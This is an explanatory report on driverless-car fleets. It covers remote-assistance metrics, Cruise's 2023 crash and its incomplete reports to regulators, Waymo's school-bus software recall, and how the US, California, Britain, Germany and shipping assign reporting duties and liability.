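May Mobility's warning about misleading numbers only hints at a better objection, which is that companies could treat a published rate as a target. Suppose one company's cars request help every 100 miles and its operators are wrong 1% of the time. A second company's cars request help every 1,000 miles, but its operators are wrong 20% of the time. The second company's cars would look ten times as independent, yet they would receive a wrong answer every 5,000 miles, compared with every 10,000 at the first. A company could also cut its rate immediately by having its cars proceed when uncertain instead of requesting help. Markey's office is therefore wrong to treat frequent requests as a sign of danger in themselves, because a car that requests help when uncertain may be safer than one that does not.

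Keeping the rate of help requests secret also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot tell how much a fleet relies on its operators. Waymo's published staffing figures work out at one hour of operator time for every 340 miles. If an average request took 20 seconds and operators were busy 70% of the time, its cars would be requesting help about every three miles. If operators mostly sat waiting, the interval could be hundreds of miles. A city needs to know which is closer to the truth to judge how the fleet would cope with a blackout.

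Companies could reduce the risk of a misleading target by publishing several numbers together, including requests per 1,000 miles by type, the share of answers that changed what the car did, the share that were wrong, and how long the slowest 5% of requests took. If a company's cars started guessing instead of asking for help, it would report fewer requests, but the guesses could show up in its crashes and traffic offences. Regulators could receive the figures first and publish them a few months later, which would protect most of the information a competitor could use.

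## Reporting, investigating and correcting failures

When a driverless car hits someone or passes a signalling school bus, every other car in the fleet may be running the same software and could repeat the mistake. The company has to detect the failure, limit the danger while it looks for the cause, save the evidence and tell the authorities. It then has to fix the cause and check that the fix worked.

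### Correcting a fleet instead of a driver

Each fine corrects at most one human driver, but fines can change how people drive across a city. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Illegal passes fell from at least 10,000 a year to a little over 7,000, and the district's transport director says fewer drivers now reoffend.

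Fines have much less effect on a driverless fleet. If each of the 24 violations that the district had attributed to Waymo by January 2026 brought a $300 ticket, the total would be $7,200. The cars' behaviour changes through software updates, which can reach thousands of them within days. But an update can also introduce a new fault in all of them. Even a tiny error can matter. In 2021, a rounding error shut down the automation of a Pony.ai test car in California. According to the California State Assembly, the car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds, and the recall covered three vehicles.

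A company can also stop its whole fleet, which no authority can do with human drivers. This prevents new trips immediately, but the cars still have to get off the road, and passengers may switch to human drivers, who crash more often. A narrower restriction is often better. In June 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The company had no permanent fix yet and had changed the scope of its operations in the meantime (NHTSA, 2026). It had also changed operations across its fleet that April as an interim remedy for a fault involving flooded roads (Waymo, 2026).

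The company should save the evidence before it changes anything. For a car that received remote assistance, this means the sensor data, the software version, the question sent to the operator, the operator's answer, and the video as the operator saw it. The operator's video is needed because the car's recording can be clear even if the operator was looking at a frozen picture.

### The Cruise collision

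On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped, then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet, Smart Cities Dive reported. She survived with serious injuries.

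Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car that stays in its lane can cause another one. Cruise's software had classified this crash as a side collision. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had failed to locate the woman and had misjudged both which part of it hit her and its own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

The car began to pull over almost immediately, so the contractor's remote assistance staff had no time to assess the scene. They seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to discover it independently early the next morning. An internal investigation reconstructed nearly every other detail of the accident but could not establish exactly what the remote staff had seen, according to Fortune (2024).

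#### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials on 3 October, knew about the dragging before those briefings.

Cruise's staff planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise said that its car had dragged the woman. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. They gave journalists a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit her.

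That afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that omitted the dragging, although the form required a description of events after the crash. Cruise also gave NHTSA the full video that day, but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the accident, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise's 30-day report did mention the dragging (Smith, 2024).

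This evidence does not suggest that the whole company conspired to hide the dragging. Cruise employees say they showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments on 3 October and discussed the dragging with them. But the investigators worked for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and could not determine which video the California DMV had seen. Smith adds that the investigators' report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM.

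The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its employees (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). Two months later, Cruise admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The taxi service never reopened, and GM stopped funding it in late 2024.

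#### Technical and management failures

Cruise needed different corrections for what went wrong in the car and what went wrong in the company.

| Failure | Kind | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| The software misjudged the impact and moved the car | Technical | Stay still after hitting a person until someone confirms that nobody is underneath |
| The crisis team did not learn what the remote staff knew | Management | Have operators report directly to the person leading the response |
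| Staff relied on a video to disclose the dragging | Management | State the most serious facts in words |
| The written report omitted the dragging | Management | Have someone outside the press and legal teams check each report against the evidence |

Better software could have prevented the car from dragging the woman, but Cruise's managers would still have put the company's reputation ahead of a complete account. Full disclosure afterwards would not have reduced her injuries. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, which addressed the technical fault but could not by itself restore the regulators' trust.

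The division is imperfect. Someone at Cruise had to decide that a car could move after a collision without waiting for a person to look, so the technical failure came partly from a choice about how to use remote staff.

### The school bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably already happened.

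Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on to clear the road. The older feature had not caused this problem before, so testing the new prediction method by itself might not have revealed it.

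| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the faulty release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | The Atlanta incident; Waymo also dates the first known case of the fault to this day |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the fix and assures Austin's school district that updates are in place |
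| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 20 November | The district counts 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's assurance |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district counts 24 violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo owned all the recalled vehicles and had already updated them, so the recall required no garage visits. The filing mainly put the defect and the remedy on the public record. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

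Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes a Waymo car that drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. while it worked on the problem. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had complied and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to halt its cars (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

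Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers, which gave it an argument for refusing. Cameras have recorded thousands of violations by Austin's human drivers, but a fair comparison also needs the number of times that Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus. Even if Waymo's cars did better, that would not justify leaving a known fault in place, because a company loses little by making every car wait. Waymo could at least have kept its cars off the streets with the most bus stops during those hours.

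#### Whether the fix worked

Waymo told the district that the updates were in place on the same day it began a 12-day installation. Five violations followed, but some of the five cars may still have had the old software, so the violations do not prove that the fix failed. They do show that Waymo was wrong to give the district that assurance.

The later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. According to the district's transport director, two or three more violations followed. A car-park test can show whether the software recognises a bus's lights and stop arm, but it may not recreate the traffic in which the software classifies the car as blocking the road.

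The violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. A remote operator wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. Waymo's update stopped its cars from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for a school bus, but it did not protect against a wrong answer from an operator. A company that tests only whether it has removed the original cause can report success while its cars still pass buses for other reasons, so the test has to cover the whole system, including the operators.

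In November 2026, NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the software fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Its new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo linked 12 citations before 17 November 2025 to the original fault. If NHTSA counted all 12, at least 13 incidents must have come after the fix, more than the Austin district's public totals up to January can account for.

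Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. The district's earlier figure was 1.5 violations a week. Dividing three by a weekly rate gives the number of weeks without a violation needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is now lower. Two clean school weeks would therefore be good evidence of some improvement, while showing a 90% fall, to 0.15 a week, would take 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20. Austin's schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the start of April and early November 2026, so Waymo's record is good evidence of a large improvement there, provided that the cameras still catch violations and the district still issues citations for them. The record does not show which change brought the improvement, and a city without bus cameras might not notice a violation.

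In November 2025 Waymo had no such record. Waymo says it validated the update before installing it, but the recall report does not describe the tests. Waymo could not reasonably have waited 20 weeks to install a fix, but it could have installed it at once and kept its cars away from school buses where possible until it had the evidence. Replaying thousands of recorded bus encounters through the new software would have shortened the wait, especially if Waymo had also had its operators answer the cars' queries.

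### What US crash reports leave out

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was operating at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Under the version of its order in force since June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo filed a report on 28 January 2026 about a collision with a child in Santa Monica five days earlier.

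Cruise had to report within one day and send an update after ten. A longer deadline gives a company time to collect the facts but delays any federal response to a dangerous fault. Critics warned that relaxing the rules would make patterns of malfunctions harder to spot, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change as more efficient (School Bus Fleet).

The order's biggest omission is failures that do not cause a crash. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, but they do not have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. This helps explain why NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

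Crash reports also contain little about remote operators. The form has a field for who was driving, which should identify a remote driver, but Tesla omitted the operator from that field in two reports. The form has no separate fields for the car's request to a remote assistant, the assistant's response or the video delay. A company can include these details in its written description, but investigators cannot easily search or compare descriptions across thousands of crashes.

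NHTSA had to request this information separately for the school bus incidents. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how remote assistants decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus, when each car requested help, and how Waymo changes the assistants' screens. It also asked for video of any assistance and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Failing to answer can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. The letter shows that NHTSA can get detailed evidence about operators once it opens an investigation, but it needs some of that evidence earlier to decide which incidents to investigate.

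The form would be more useful with a few more fields, such as whether an operator was connected, the question and answer, and the time of each. Companies could also report serious traffic offences that follow an operator's advice, even without a crash. This would take some extra work, but most companies already log their assistance sessions.

### California's enforcement rules

California has gone further than the federal government in requiring reports of failures other than crashes. Before the DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV did not want to do either, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

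The DMV can now order such a cut itself. It can also restrict where, when, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, or require a person on board in certain conditions. These powers would cover a restriction like the one Austin's school district wanted. To have it lifted, the company would submit data showing how it had dealt with the problem, so it would have a strong reason to verify its own fixes.

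#### Notices without penalties

Police officers in California can now issue a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its autonomous cars breaks a traffic law. The Assembly dates this power from 1 January 2026, but the law firm blog Inside Global Tech dates it from 1 July. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The DMV can then request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

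The notice carries no set penalty, and the DMV depends on the company to report itself. An officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the police do not have to send the DMV a copy. The Assembly's paper found no clear way for the police to check that the notice reached the DMV. Having the police send a copy straight to the DMV would solve this problem cheaply.

#### Which stopped cars count

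Companies must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it remotely. The report covers how long the car stood there, what the company did to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars in the fleet stopped at the same time.

This definition would leave out most of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout, because the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. At most

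1,593 × 0.04 ≈ 64

would have counted as immobilisations. A car that blocked an ambulance for 20 minutes while waiting for an operator's advice, and then drove away, would not appear in these reports. Requiring a report for any stop of more than a few minutes that blocks traffic would capture the effect of overloaded operators much better.

#### Thirty seconds and two minutes

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on the road. In the blackout, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. The 30-second limit also applies to the voice link in each car. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, so a recorded message or a general call centre would not be enough.

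The rule limits how long an official waits for an answer, but not how long a car may block a fire engine afterwards. It also does not specify how many simultaneous calls a company must be able to take, so a company with two people answering calls could meet the limit on ordinary days but miss it badly in an earthquake.

Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area electronically. According to the California DMV, a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no more of its cars may enter. A car at 15 mph covers half a mile in two minutes, so many cars could be outside a small zone by then. A car that has lost its connection or is stuck behind stopped traffic could not comply. Keeping other cars out is more reliable, since they only need a new route.

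These rules are in force, though the DMV is phasing in some provisions. They may change, because the Teamsters union has promised to sue and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### Who answers for the vehicle

A human driver is normally responsible for both the driving and any offence. When there is no driver, the law has to make someone else responsible, and an operator who only gives advice is a poor choice.

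| Jurisdiction | Who answers for the vehicle | Position of the remote operator | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company with the permit, which the rules call the manufacturer | Works under the company's permit; a remote driver also needs a personal one | In force, with some provisions phased in |
| Great Britain | An authorised company for how the vehicle drives; a licensed operating company for dealing with problems on trips without a responsible person on board | Works for the licensed company | Act passed in 2024; full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
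| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, with separate duties for the manufacturer | A technical supervisor has personal legal duties | In force since 2021 |
| International shipping | A human master, who may be ashore | Acts under the master's responsibility | No binding code yet |

California's system relies mainly on permits and reports. A company must show that it can pay damages, through insurance or other means, but the courts decide who owes what after a crash.

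Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more explicitly. The authorised company is responsible if a car misreads a traffic light, while the licensed operating company is responsible if the car then stands in a junction because nobody responds to its request. Under the Act, a vehicle is driving autonomously only if no person is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore could not get its cars authorised as self-driving if it relied on remote staff to brake at the last moment.

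The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. These offences target the kind of reporting failure that Cruise committed. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government said in 2025 that small passenger services could start under permits from spring 2026, before the full system is ready.

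In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for the harm it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong. An injured person therefore does not have to prove whether a software fault or a mistake by the technical supervisor caused the accident. For autonomous driving, the law caps this liability at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, who can be liable for negligence.

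German law also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data whenever the technical supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near misses. These records would preserve much of the evidence about operators that American crash reports leave out. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving for a five-year trial and treats the person driving remotely as the driver.

Shipping law assumes that a master is on board. The International Maritime Organization scheduled the adoption of a voluntary code for autonomous ships for May 2026 and plans for a binding code to take effect in January 2032. Its working group agreed that every ship should have a human master who can intervene, wherever that person is, and that one master might be responsible for several ships. Making one person responsible clarifies who is accountable after an accident. But if two ships need help at once,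 the master may be accountable for a ship that nobody has time to command, unless the company provides someone who can take over.
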